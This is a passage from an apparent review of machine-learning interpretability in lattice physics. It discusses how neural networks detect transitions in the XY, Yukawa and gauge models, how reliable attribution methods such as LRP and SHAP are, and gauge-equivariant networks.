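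When they converted the angles to vorticity before training, the predicted temperature did move towards T_KT as L grew, with the gap shrinking roughly as 1/(ln L)². They concluded that the network trained on raw angles was probably using some global feature with a suitable threshold for each lattice size, and suggested that this feature was the magnetisation.

The missing drift is weak evidence for that proposal. Beach and colleagues trained a separate network for each lattice size L, using labels that put the boundary at the same temperature for every size. A separate energy threshold for each size could reproduce those labels just as well.

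### Learning by confusion

Their second experiment used learning by confusion, a method that van Nieuwenburg, Liu and Huber had introduced for finding a transition whose temperature is unknown. It works as follows:

1. Choose a trial temperature T* and label every configuration by whether its temperature is below or above T*, even if this boundary is physically meaningless.
2. Train a new network on these labels and record its accuracy on held-out configurations.
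3. Repeat for many values of T* and plot accuracy against T*.

When the proposed boundary is at either end of the temperature range, all configurations have the same label, so the accuracy is trivially perfect. In between, a false boundary should be harder to learn than the real one, because it separates configurations that look alike. The plot of accuracy against boundary position should therefore resemble a W, with the middle peak at the transition.

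Beach and colleagues did not get a W-shaped accuracy curve when they trained on raw angles. At L = 64, the accuracy was above 98.5% for every trial boundary below T_KT, so the curve did not show where the true boundary lay. Unequal class sizes do not explain this accuracy, because with evenly spaced temperatures, always answering "high" would be right only 86% of the time for a boundary at 0.5. The network could evidently tell one low temperature from another, and Beach and colleagues took this as support for the idea that it was using the magnetisation, which falls steadily as the lattice warms.

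On vorticity data the W appeared, but its middle peak lay near 1.0 instead of at T_KT, about 0.89. The peak did not move closer to T_KT on larger lattices, much like the heat-capacity peak, which also stays above it. Beach and colleagues called this "troubling" because a false boundary was easier for the networks to learn than the real one, even when the vortices were given directly as input.

Arnold and Schäfer later explained the misplaced peak by calculating the confusion curve of the best possible classifier, which uses only the energy, for a 60 × 60 XY lattice. The curve peaked near T = 1, where the heat capacity also peaks, and they concluded that detecting vortices is not the optimal strategy for this task.

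Issa and Scalettar (2026), in *Learning by Confusion Locates a Parametrization-Dependent Fisher Information Maximum*, derived what fixes the peak in general. Raising T* slightly moves the configurations at that temperature from the "high" class to the "low" class. Those that the best classifier already calls low become correct, and the rest become errors. The accuracy therefore peaks where the classifier splits the configurations at the boundary half and half. From this they showed that the error is approximately

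0.80/(R√F)

where R is the width of the temperature range and F is the Fisher information, again the lattice's total heat capacity over T² if the temperatures are evenly spaced. In tests on four other lattice models, the confusion peak and the maximum of F differed by less than 3% of the peak's width. The same Ising configurations gave different finite-size estimates when the temperatures were evenly spaced in T, in ln T or in 1/T, so the estimate depends partly on how the physicist chose to sample.

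Issa and Scalettar did not test the XY model, but their formula is also relevant to the missing W. At low temperature the XY model's heat capacity is about 1/2 per spin, so F grows as 1/T² and the error shrinks as T falls. For a 64 × 64 lattice and the temperature range of the 2017 experiment, the formula gives an error of about 0.5% or less for any boundary below T_KT. A network that used only the energy could therefore also exceed 98.5% accuracy at all these boundaries.

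### Magnetisation or energy?

Beach and colleagues showed that their convolutional network classified accurately, that its predicted temperature did not drift, and that it could learn almost any boundary at low temperature. They inferred that it did so using the magnetisation, and they presented this as an inference. They did not compare the network's activations with the magnetisation or intervene on the activations.

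The inference was reasonable at the time, because other methods had found the magnetisation in similar data. *Machine Learning of Frustrated Classical Spin Models. II. Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (Wang and Zhai, 2018) looked for the quadratic functions of the spins that varied most across a set of XY configurations. One of the three leading functions was the squared magnetisation, up to a constant. The magnetisation is therefore prominent in the data, but a classifier need not use it.

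Suchsland and Wessel (2018), in *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks*, tested the hypothesis by examining a simpler network, with a single layer of twelve 2 × 2 filters, trained on 32 × 32 lattices. About half the filters computed differences between neighbouring angles. These differences alone would give the wrong result where an angle just below 2π is next to one just above 0, because the numbers differ greatly although the arrows are almost parallel. Four other filters corrected this error. Each group's contribution varied widely among configurations of equal energy, but the total input to the neuron under study was almost a linear function of the energy.

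The network's confusion curve also had the same shape as the curve for an energy threshold, but with lower accuracy. At low temperature it tended to follow the magnetisation curve too. On vorticity data, a network of the same design closely matched a threshold on vortex density. That density changes fastest near the heat-capacity peak, so the network placed the transition at too high a temperature, even though it had a physically relevant quantity to use.

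These results make the energy at least as good a candidate as the magnetisation for what the deeper network of 2017 computed, though they don't settle the question. One simple way to distinguish the two would be to add 2πx/L to the angle at horizontal position x, which turns the arrows through one full circle across the lattice. At low temperature and L = 64, this reduces the magnetisation almost to zero but changes the energy by only about 0.005 per spin and leaves nearly all vorticities unchanged. A network that relied on the magnetisation would therefore give a different answer.

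### A network that could have found the vortices

Perhaps the convolutional network ignored vortices because its design made them hard to compute. Beach and colleagues therefore built a network whose first three layers can calculate the vorticity exactly:

- Four 2 × 2 filters, each containing one +1, one −1 and two zeros, compute the angle differences along the four sides of every square.
- A fixed sawtooth function shifts each difference into the range from −π to π.
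- A final filter adds the four shifted differences with equal weights.

Further layers then classify the configuration from the result. The researchers built in the sawtooth, which would be the hardest step for an ordinary network to approximate, so training had to find only a few simple weights. They trained three versions of the network ten times each, on lattices from L = 8 to L = 72.

| Version | Loss for L below 16 | Loss for L above 32 | Output of the vorticity layer after training |
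|---|---|---|---|
| Vorticity weights fixed | Much the highest | Lowest | Exact vorticity |
| Vorticity weights as the starting point, then free to change | Lower | Higher than the fixed version | Vorticity from L = 32 upwards, but not on small lattices |
| Random starting weights | Lower | Higher than the fixed version | Unrelated to vorticity at every size |

On small lattices, training moved the second version away from the vortex solution, so computing vortices was a handicap there. On lattices of about L = 32 (roughly 1,000 spins) and larger, a network that started at the vortex solution stayed there, but one that started from random weights never reached it.

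The lower loss of the fixed version does not prove that vortices are the better feature. The second version also computed vorticity on large lattices and still did worse, and Beach and colleagues suggest that the fixed version benefited from having fewer weights to train. Vorticity cannot contain any information about the temperature that the raw angles lack, so its advantage must come from making the rest of the training easier. Beach and colleagues could not tell whether the vortex solution had the lowest possible loss for the adjustable networks. They also added a penalty to push the middle layer's outputs towards whole numbers, but the outputs collapsed to around zero.

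### Later detection of the transition

Much of the later work gave the network prepared features. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2018), in *Machine learning of phase transitions in the percolation and XY models*, avoided vorticity because of the 2017 result. They used raw spins on small lattices and a different prepared input on larger ones. Sharma and Simula (2021), in *Machine learning classification of two-dimensional vortex configurations*, identified a Kosterlitz-Thouless transition in a model superfluid without phase labels, but they used vortices as input. Methods that group similar configurations, such as diffusion maps, needed less preparation of the input, and according to *Learning thermodynamics and topological order of the 2D XY model* (2024), they have begun to give quantitative predictions.

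Mochizuki and Miyajima (2025), in *Machine-Learning Detection of the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless Transitions*, describe two methods meant to need little or no advance knowledge. In phase classification, a network learns the phases of a well-understood model and then classifies configurations of another. In temperature identification, a network learns to predict the temperature of each configuration, and the physicist looks for a change of pattern in its last layer of weights. They tested both methods on the eight-state clock model and an XXZ model. Arrows in the clock model can point in only eight directions, and the model has two Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transitions. Arrows in the XXZ model can also tilt out of the plane.

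| Model and method | Input | Estimated transition | Monte Carlo value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock model, temperature identification | Raw spins | 0.410 and 0.921 | 0.4259(4) and 0.8936(7) |
| XXZ model, phase classification | Vortices | 0.603(5) | 0.606 |
| XXZ model, temperature identification | Vortices | No unique value | 0.606 |

The clock-model result is the most impressive, since the network received neither vortices nor phase labels and still came within 4% of both transitions. The XXZ results relied on feature engineering, since the input was vortices, although the article's comparison table lists it as "not necessary". The close agreement for phase classification also depends on extrapolation. Its estimates rose from 0.574 at L = 48 to 0.584 at L = 112, while the conventional estimates fell towards the same limit. Temperature identification found three changes of pattern in the XXZ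 model, but only one seemed related to the transition. The other two marked the first appearance of vortices and the steepest rise in their density.

Fan, Li and Xue (2026), in *Machine-learning extraction of size-dependent temperature scales in the 2D XY model*, again used raw XY angles, but with a much deeper convolutional network and lattices up to L = 256. They trained it only at temperatures below 0.1 and above 3.9, so the labels contained no information about T_KT. This time the 50% crossing drifted downwards as L increased, consistent with the expected logarithmic form, and stayed close to the peak of the magnetic susceptibility.

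The drift does not show that the network detected vortices. The susceptibility measures fluctuations of the magnetisation. At any fixed temperature, the magnetisation shrinks as the lattice grows, so it would also cross a fixed threshold at lower temperatures on larger lattices. Fan and colleagues did not test which quantity the network used, and they present the crossing as a finite-size temperature scale, not a precise measurement of T_KT.

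## The Yukawa model: reading an observable out of a network

Researchers who examined the Ising and XY networks compared them with quantities they already had in mind, such as the magnetisation, the energy or the vortices. Blücher and colleagues instead tried to derive an observable (a measurable quantity) from the network itself. They trained a network on configurations of a lattice field theory, scored its filters by how much each contributed to the answer, and used the highest-scoring one to write down an observable that was not on their original list.

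### Three phases and one number to infer

The scalar Yukawa model describes a field φ that interacts with fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons. It has two dimensions of space and one of time, which the simulation treats as the three directions of a cubic lattice. The action of the field is

S = Σₙ [−2κ Σ_μ φ(n)φ(n+μ) + (1 − 2λ)φ(n)² + λφ(n)⁴]

where n runs over the sites and μ over the three directions. The fermions multiply the probability of each configuration by a further factor, which does not contain κ. Blücher and colleagues included this factor in their simulations but barely explored its effects.

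The coupling κ, called the hopping parameter, controls how neighbouring sites influence each other. When κ is large and positive, neighbours tend to have the same sign, so the magnetisation M, the average of φ over the lattice, is nonzero. This is the ferromagnetic phase. When κ is large and negative, the signs alternate as on a chessboard. M then vanishes, but the staggered magnetisation M_s, the average of φ after flipping its sign at every second site, does not. This is the antiferromagnetic phase. The symmetric, or paramagnetic, phase lies between the two, and both averages vanish there.

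The network had to infer κ from a single configuration of a 16 × 16 × 16 lattice. This requires more than identifying the phase, because the network must also order configurations within each phase. The researchers already knew κ, since they had chosen it themselves, and used the task to make the network find features that vary with κ.

They divided the range of κ into 140 bins of width 0.005 and generated 200 training configurations for each. Every configuration appeared twice, the second time with all its signs reversed, so that the network would treat the two signs alike.

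### Layer-wise relevance propagation

To find out which parts of the network mattered, Blücher and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that works backwards from the output:

1. Run the network on one configuration and choose the output neuron with the largest activation. That activation is the total relevance, and all other output neurons get zero.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons of the previous layer according to what each contributed to its input. A neuron with activation a, connected by a weight w, contributes aw.
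3. Add up the shares that reach each neuron, and repeat the division until the input layer.

Each step only divides up what is already there, so the total relevance is the same in every layer.

Suppose an output neuron receives signals from two neurons with activations 2 and 1, through weights 3 and −2. Their contributions are 6 and −2, so the output is 4. The simplest rule, which *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) lists as LRP-0, gives the two neurons relevances of 4 × 6/4 = 6 and 4 × (−2)/4 = −2. The z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions, so it gives them relevances of 4 and 0. Both pairs add up to 4, but the z⁺ relevances don't show that the second neuron lowered the output.

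Blücher and colleagues used the w² rule in the first layer of weights and the z⁺ rule in every later layer. The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the input values, so an input equal to zero can still receive relevance. A set of scores can therefore conserve total relevance and still be wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that any method that conserves the total trivially passes a test of conservation.

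### A network given the standard observables

For their first experiment, the researchers reduced each configuration to 18 numbers: the absolute values of M and M_s, and a correlation function at 16 separations in time. The correlation function measures how strongly field values a given number of time steps apart vary together. They then used a fully connected network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons to infer κ from these numbers.

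It did well in both ordered phases, where one of the magnetisations changes steadily with κ and so determines κ. Its predictions were mediocre in the symmetric phase, where both magnetisations are close to zero and the correlation function is nearly the same for κ and −κ.

This near-symmetry comes from the action, which does not change if we reverse the sign of κ and of the field at every second site. The researchers made κ and −κ even harder to distinguish by giving the network the absolute value of the correlation function, to remove negative correlations that they regarded as lattice artefacts. For small κ, the average product of neighbouring field values is proportional to κ, so its sign would have distinguished the two.

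LRP gave M high relevance in the ferromagnetic phase and M_s high relevance in the antiferromagnetic phase. In the symmetric phase, much of the relevance went to the correlation function at zero separation. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, gave similar importances and had the same trouble in the symmetric phase. Blücher and colleagues concluded that the 18 numbers lacked information that the raw configurations might still contain.

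### Five small filters

Their second network received the raw field. Its first layer had five convolutional filters, each a 2 × 2 × 2 block of weights. The network then replaced negative values with zero, kept the largest value in each small block, and passed these maxima through two fully connected layers. A penalty on the absolute size of the filter weights pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. This network inferred κ accurately in all three phases.

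For a photograph, LRP typically produces a heat map of the important pixels. Such a map is of little use for a lattice configuration, because the action is the same at every site and no region is special. Blücher and colleagues therefore summed each filter's relevance over all positions and plotted the resulting score for each filter against κ.

| Filter | Learned weights | Phase where it stands out | Matching quantity |
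|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All zero | None | None |
| 1 | Two neighbouring sites against the pair diagonally opposite | Symmetric | Unknown at first |
| 2 | Equal size, alternating signs | Antiferromagnetic | M_s |
| 3 and 4 | Nearly uniform, with opposite signs | Ferromagnetic | M |

The network uses two filters for the magnetisation because it replaces negative values with zero. On a lattice that points mostly down, a filter with positive weights gives a negative result, which becomes zero. A second filter with negative weights gives a positive result on the same lattice. The two-neuron Ising network needed a pair of neurons with opposite weights for much the same reason.

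### From a filter to a formula

The symmetric-phase filter was harder to interpret. Principal component analysis, which identifies the linear combinations of field values that vary most, had found only M and M_s. Averaging the filter's raw output over the lattice does not help either, because each field value enters equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so the average is zero.

The network does not average the raw output, however. It first sets negative values to zero, and when the values average to zero, this leaves exactly half of their average absolute value. With this in mind, Blücher and colleagues defined

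O = (1/N) Σₙ |φ(n) + φ(n+μ₁) − φ(n+μ₂+μ₃) − φ(n+μ₁+μ₂+μ₃)|

where N is the number of sites and μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ are single steps in the three directions. In words, we add the field values at two neighbouring sites, subtract the same sum for the pair diagonally across, take the absolute value, and average over the lattice.

In the symmetric phase this observable rises roughly in proportion to κ. When the researchers added it to the 18 numbers in the first experiment, the fully connected network became about as accurate in that phase as the convolutional one.

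O is useful because κ multiplies only one quantity in the action, the sum of φ(n)φ(n+μ) over all neighbouring pairs. The best possible estimate of κ therefore needs only this sum, just as the optimal Ising classifier needs only the energy.

O measures part of this sum indirectly. In a simplified case where the field is always +1 or −1 and only neighbours along μ₁ are correlated, with an average product c, the average of O is

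3/2 + c − c²/2

This increases as c goes from −1 to 1, and c increases with κ. In the full model, diagonal neighbours are correlated too, and O falls to zero if every site has the same value.

Blücher and colleagues interpreted O as a measure of kinetic contributions, meaning how much the field changes from place to place. This fits with the neighbour products making up the kinetic part of the lattice action. The analysis led them to information missing from their list, but a physicist could also have found it by looking at what κ multiplies in the action. The full sum over neighbours would be a better observable for this task than O.

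### How much the filters explain

Blücher and colleagues call their reconstruction of O a "heuristic attempt", and it does not exactly match what the network computes. O averages absolute values over the whole lattice, whereas the network keeps the largest value in each block and processes the results further. The five filters have 40 weights in total, and the two layers after them have about 475,000. The researchers acknowledge that these later layers are opaque and leave some doubt about the exact decision rules. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on networks that classify sprays of particles, says more generally that attribution methods "report which inputs matter, but not how the network combines them".

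The ferromagnetic filters also had fairly high relevance in the symmetric phase, which the researchers took to mean that the network still used the magnetisation there. Another possible reason is that these filters also carry information about κ when M is zero. After negative values are set to zero, a uniform filter responds to any small patch whose values share its sign, even if the patches cancel across the lattice. This response is stronger when neighbouring values share a sign more often. A relevance score for the whole filter cannot distinguish the two uses.

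The improved accuracy of the fully connected network shows that O contains the missing information, but not that the convolutional network computes O. A more direct test would be to set the output of the symmetric-phase filter to zero and see whether accuracy falls mainly in that phase, but Blücher and colleagues do not report doing this.

O also depends partly on the lattice, because it is sensitive to sign changes between nearest neighbours, which have no counterpart in a continuous field. Blücher and colleagues therefore describe what the network learned as a feature of the discretisation. All their configurations used lattices of the same size, so the results do not show how O behaves as the lattice grows.

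### Comparing outputs with known observables

Two years earlier, *Regressive and generative neural networks for scalar field theory* (Zhou, Endrődi and colleagues, 2018) had studied a network more simply, by comparing its output with known observables. The paper studied a complex scalar field in one dimension of space and one of time. The field's particle density stays near zero until the chemical potential reaches about 0.94, then rises as the potential increases further.

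Ordinary simulations fail for this theory because the action has an imaginary part. Zhou and colleagues therefore rewrote the theory in terms of four sets of integers, k₁, k₂, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, on the links of a 10 × 200 lattice. They trained a convolutional network to separate configurations at chemical potentials of 0.91 and 1.05, then applied it to configurations at values in between. Its output closely followed both the density and the squared field, although the training labels contained neither.

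This correlation does not show which quantity the network used, because the density and the squared field are strongly correlated with each other. Zhou and colleagues learned more by withholding the k₂ integers, whose sum is proportional to the density. They trained new networks on k₁, ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ alone, and in every case the average output began to rise near the same threshold.

Most surprisingly, the sum of the k₁ integers is uncorrelated with the density, and neither the density nor the squared field can be calculated from k₁ alone. Zhou and colleagues inferred that k₁ contains "strong hidden features" but did not identify them.

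One simple candidate is the number of links where k₁ is not zero. The k integers form closed loops, and the density measures how often these loops wind around the time direction. A winding loop can also step left or right, and each such step makes a k₁ integer non-zero. Left and right steps cancel in the sum of k₁ but not in the count of non-zero links, so more loops would probably mean a higher count. Zhou and colleagues did not include this count in their published correlations.

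### How reliable are attribution scores?

In deep networks, the z⁺ rule can produce scores that hardly depend on which output they are supposed to explain. Each backward step under this rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting vector into the same pattern, apart from its overall size. They also started from random relevances at the output of a six-layer image network and obtained almost identical patterns at the input.

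The effect may be weaker in the Yukawa network, which has fewer layers. Blücher and colleagues report no test for it. If the effect is strong, a filter's score would mostly reflect how active the filter is. A uniform filter is active in a magnetised lattice whatever the later layers do with its output, so the plot of relevance against κ would still show the phases. The plot alone is therefore weak evidence of what the network relies on. The gain in accuracy from adding O is better evidence that the filter pointed to something useful.

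Binder, Weber and colleagues, who include several of LRP's inventors, defended the method against a related criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Critics had randomised the weights in a network's later layers and found that LRP's heat maps changed too little. Binder and colleagues showed that pure noise would do very well in this test, and that strongly active parts of a network tend to remain important after randomisation. When they instead blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, several versions of LRP did better than derivative-based methods. Their argument undermines randomisation as a way to rank methods, but the theorem about the z⁺ rule still holds.

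Later comparisons have not produced a generally accepted ranking. LRP ranked first in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), a study of networks trained on gene activity, but the researchers had chosen the propagation rules using the same test that they used for the comparison. Tests that remove inputs must replace them with something, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the replacement. The criteria for a faithful explanation also conflict with one another, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

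Correlated inputs cause a more basic problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are correlated and interchangeable, no ranking of their importance can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and rank every input. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. The inputs in the first Yukawa experiment overlap, because the correlation function at zero separation is the average squared field minus M² and M_s². A retrained network might therefore divide the relevance differently between the correlation function and the magnetisations. The agreement with the random forest makes the broad pattern more credible, but not the exact share of relevance assigned to each input.

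Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. Their theorem covers methods that are linear in the model and whose scores add up to the change in its output. One of these is SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

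SHAP has had mixed results in intervention tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. The correlation was about 0.26 for the size of the effect and close to zero for its direction.

Known equations allow a stricter check. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos. They calculated from the equations how each forecast should depend on its inputs, and compared this with the results of LRP and other methods. Although the network explained 99.99% of the variance, its sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were best. They also found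 that the methods measure different things, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong.

### Other uses on lattice data

Before the Yukawa study, Casert, Vieijra and colleagues applied interpretability methods to lattice configurations of the active Ising model, a nonequilibrium system, in *Interpretable machine learning for inferring the phase boundaries in a nonequilibrium system* (2018). They argued that such methods are needed to make sure that a network's classification is physically relevant.

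*CNN-Based Classifier for Automated Identification of Magnetic States in Spin Dynamics Simulations* (2026), a later example, describes a network that sorts images of simulated spin patterns into nine magnetic states. The paper's heat maps for three sample images are brightest where the spin patterns are. They show that the network responded to the patterns and not the background, but they do not identify a physical quantity.

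Heat maps can also fail to show anything recognisable. *Interpretable, calibrated neural networks for analysis and understanding of inelastic neutron scattering data* (2020) describes a network trained to infer a material's magnetic interactions from simulated neutron measurements. The network's heat map did not match physical intuition, so the researchers built a simpler network in which each filter fed directly into the classification.

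Aarts, Bachtis and Lucini (2021), in *Interpreting machine learning functions as physical observables*, proposed a way to use a network's output without first interpreting its filters. They treat the output as an observable and analyse it with standard tools such as finite-size scaling. They also multiply it by an adjustable field and add the product to the system's energy. Changing the field can drive the system from disorder to order, even when the symmetry behind the transition is unknown.

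## Gauge fields: local rules, loops and built-in symmetry

The variables in the Ising, XY and Yukawa models sit on the sites of the lattice, but in gauge theories, which describe electromagnetism and the nuclear forces, they sit on the links between sites. Many different configurations of a gauge theory describe the same physical state. A network has to find quantities that are the same in all of these configurations, unless researchers build it so that it can use only such quantities.

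### One state, many configurations

The simplest example is the Ising gauge theory, which Carrasquilla and Melko studied alongside the ordinary Ising magnet. Every link of a square lattice carries a spin of +1 or −1, and the energy is

E = −J Σ σ₁σ₂σ₃σ₄

where the sum runs over plaquettes, the smallest squares of the lattice, and each term multiplies the four spins around one of them. A plaquette lowers the energy if its product is +1, which is true of 8 of the 16 possible spin patterns.

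Flipping all four spins that meet at one site leaves the product around every plaquette unchanged, because each plaquette with a corner there contains exactly two of them. This flip is a gauge transformation, and we can make one independently at every site. On a 16 × 16 lattice, 2²⁵⁵ spin configurations (about 6 × 10⁷⁶) therefore describe each physical state. A single spin has no physical meaning, since a gauge transformation can always reverse it.

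The product of the spins along a closed path does not depend on the description. A path that enters a site also leaves it, so a flip at that site changes two factors and the signs cancel. Physicists call such a product a Wilson loop. In this theory, a large Wilson loop equals the product of all the plaquettes inside it. On a lattice with periodic boundaries, a path can also close by leaving one edge and returning at the opposite one. The product along a path that does this in the time direction is a Polyakov loop. The plaquettes alone do not determine the loops that wrap around the lattice.

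### A local rule instead of a global pattern

In two dimensions, the Ising gauge theory has no phase transition above zero temperature. Carrasquilla and Melko therefore trained networks on configurations of 512 spins to distinguish ground states, in which the product of the spins around every plaquette is +1, from infinite-temperature configurations, in which every spin is random. A fully connected network of the kind that had classified the Ising magnet stayed at 50% accuracy.

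They attribute such failures to overfitting, and gauge symmetry helps explain why it is likely in this task. One, two or three spins cannot form a closed loop, so some gauge transformation reverses the sign of their product, and the product averages zero in both classes. The smallest products whose averages differ between the classes contain the four spins of a plaquette, and only 256 of the roughly 2.8 billion possible sets of four spins are plaquettes. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which sets these are. The same kind of network reached 99% accuracy on square ice, another model without a conventional order parameter, where the four spins at each vertex of a ground state must add up to zero. Neighbouring spins therefore tend to oppose each other, so even pairs of spins distinguish the classes.

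A convolutional network with 2 × 2 filters, each large enough to cover a whole plaquette, classified all 10,000 test configurations of the gauge theory correctly. But it could have done so in two ways. Besides obeying the local rule, the ground states have a global structure: if we draw a short line across every reversed spin, the lines join into closed loops that can extend over the whole lattice. Carrasquilla and Melko separated the two features with altered test sets:

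- They flipped spins at regular positions in the ground states, one for every two plaquettes or one for every eight. This breaks the local rule but preserves the global order. Overall accuracy fell to 50% and 55%, because the network labelled most of the altered ground states as hot.
- They cut ground states into four pieces and stitched together pieces from different states. This disrupts the extended loops but leaves the local rule intact away from the seams. The network still identified the results as ground states with high confidence.

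The network had learned to check plaquettes and ignored the global loops. Only testing it on the altered states could reveal this, because the two features always occur together in the training data.

Carrasquilla and Melko then built a network by hand, with filters that recognise each of the 8 allowed and 8 forbidden plaquette patterns. It outputs "ground state" only if no forbidden pattern occurs, and it was also 100% accurate. By Arnold and Schäfer's formula, it is practically the best possible classifier for the task. The trained network computes something slightly different. It accepted a stitched state, which the hand-built network would reject because of the broken plaquettes along the seams. The training data contained states with no broken plaquettes and states with about half of them broken, so it did not determine where to draw the line between the two.

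### Shrinking the patch

Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, found out what a network needs by limiting how much of the lattice it can combine at once. Their network has three parts:

1. The first part applies the same small network to every patch of the lattice.
2. The second averages the results over all patches, which discards their positions.
3. The third turns the average into a probability for each phase.

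They trained the network with smaller and smaller patches. When the loss suddenly rises, the last reduction has removed something the task requires.

On the Ising magnet, a network limited to patches of two neighbouring spins reached a loss of almost zero, compared with 0.19 for single spins and 0.69 for guessing. The small patches also let Wetzel and Scherzer extract formulas for the magnetisation and the energy. The square of a spin is always 1, so any function of one spin is a constant plus a multiple of that spin, and the only new term in a function of two spins is their product.

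Wetzel and Scherzer then turned to SU(2) gauge theory, a simpler relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. Each link carries a 2 × 2 complex matrix U, which four real numbers a, b, c and d specify, with squares that add up to 1. A gauge transformation chooses a matrix Ω of the same kind at every site and changes the link from x to y by

U(x, y) → Ω(x) U(x, y) Ω(y)†

where † denotes the inverse. When we multiply links around a closed loop, the Ω factors at intermediate sites cancel, and taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) removes the pair that remains at the starting point. The order of multiplication matters, because these matrices do not commute.

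The theory has a confined phase, in which an isolated quark cannot exist, and a deconfined phase at higher values of the coupling β. The average Polyakov loop is zero in the confined phase and non-zero in the deconfined phase. Wetzel and Scherzer simulated lattices with two time steps and 8 × 8 × 8 positions in space, and trained a network on samples with β between 1 and 1.2 and between 3.3 and 3.5.

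| Patch size (time × space) | Loss on held-out data |
|---|---|
| 2 × 8 × 8 × 8, the whole lattice | 0.0003 |
| 2 × 8 × 1 × 1 | 0.0000001 |
| 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 0.0002 or less |
| 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 0.95 |
| Guessing | 0.69 |

The network needs both time steps at one position in space and nothing more. Such a patch contains 32 numbers. To find the formula, Wetzel and Scherzer cut every lattice into its 512 patches, trained a new network on single patches, and fitted its output (before the final sigmoid) with a second-order polynomial of 561 terms. Four terms dominated:

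7.38 a₀a₁ − 7.23 b₀b₁ − 7.30 c₀c₁ − 7.46 d₀d₁

The subscripts refer to the two links in the time direction, and the other coefficients that Wetzel and Scherzer print are smaller than 0.3. Apart from a common factor, this is the trace of U₀U₁, the Polyakov loop. The output of the whole-lattice network also correlated strongly with it.

The predicted transition was less accurate. The outputs crossed 50% at β = 1.97 ± 0.10 for the whole-lattice network and 1.99 ± 0.10 for the smallest successful patch, while a direct calculation from the configurations gave 1.880 ± 0.025. Wetzel and Scherzer attribute the discrepancy to their simulations. In the deconfined phase the average Polyakov loop should be positive or negative equally often, but they started every run with all links equal to the unit matrix, which favours positive values at large β.

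That bias probably also made the formula easier to find. If both signs had been equally common, the network would have needed the absolute value of the Polyakov loop, which no second-order polynomial in the links can express. The short time direction helped too. With four time steps, the loop would be a product of four matrices instead of two, and a general fourth-order polynomial in the 64 numbers of a patch has 814,385 terms. The method recovered the correct order parameter without being told its form, but this "non-local" quantity was only two links long.

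### Layers that multiply loops

Favoni, Ipp and colleagues (2020), in *Lattice gauge equivariant convolutional neural networks*, built the symmetry into the network instead of leaving it to training. Their network, the L-CNN, is equivariant, which means that a gauge transformation of the input transforms every internal matrix correspondingly. Each site x holds several matrices W(x), initially the plaquettes that begin and end at x. Under a gauge transformation, W(x) becomes Ω(x) W(x) Ω(x)†.

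The trainable part of the network consists mainly of two operations. A convolution brings in the matrix of a neighbouring site y by transporting it along the link,

U(x, y) W(y) U(x, y)†

and adds up such terms with adjustable weights. The factors Ω(y) cancel, so the result transforms like any other matrix at x. A bilinear layer then multiplies pairs of matrices at the same site, again with adjustable weights, and here the inner factors Ω(x)†Ω(x) cancel.

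These operations build larger loops from smaller ones. A transported plaquette corresponds to a path that steps from x to y, goes around the plaquette there, and steps back. Multiplying it by the plaquette at x gives a path that crosses two links in both directions. These crossings cancel, leaving a 1 × 2 loop. Each round of convolution and multiplication can double the enclosed area, so four rounds are enough for a 4 × 4 loop. Favoni and colleagues proved that enough layers can produce any loop that can shrink to a point, using a construction that adds one plaquette at a time. Winding loops must be supplied as extra inputs. Finally, the network takes traces, so its output does not depend on the description.

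### Comparison with ordinary networks

Favoni and colleagues compared 100 L-CNNs with 2,680 ordinary convolutional networks at calculating traced Wilson loops of four sizes from two-dimensional SU(2) configurations. All the networks trained on 10,000 lattices of 8 × 8 sites, and the test lattices were as large as 64 × 64.

A 1 × 1 loop is a plaquette, and the L-CNN received the plaquettes as input. Its typical squared error for this loop on 8 × 8 lattices was 0.00000002. The best ordinary design that received only the links had an error of 0.019, while always predicting the average would give 0.060. When the ordinary networks received the plaquettes too, their best errors also fell below 0.0000001.

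The larger loops are a fairer test because every network had both links and plaquettes there. The L-CNNs were accurate at all sizes. The ordinary networks got worse as the loops grew, and for the 4 × 4 loop even the best of them predicted only the average of the training data. The ordinary networks did worse even though they had up to about 100,000 parameters, compared with at most 39,905 in the L-CNNs.

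The partial success on small loops may have come from a shortcut in which a network estimates β from the plaquettes and outputs the loop value typical of that β. In two dimensions, the average Wilson loop on a large lattice equals the average plaquette raised to the power of the enclosed area. At the highest β in the data, the average plaquette is about 0.76, so the average loop is about 0.58 for 1 × 2, 0.34 for 2 × 2 and only 0.01 for 4 × 4. The shortcut would therefore capture some of the variation in small loops and almost none in the largest.

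*Preserving gauge invariance in neural networks* (Favoni, Ipp and colleagues, 2021) tested how much gauge transformations of the input changed the predictions of both networks. Some transformations were random, and others were optimised for each network and configuration to change the prediction as much as possible. The ordinary network had learned to be roughly invariant, but the optimised transformations still caused large errors. The L-CNN's predictions changed only by rounding errors.

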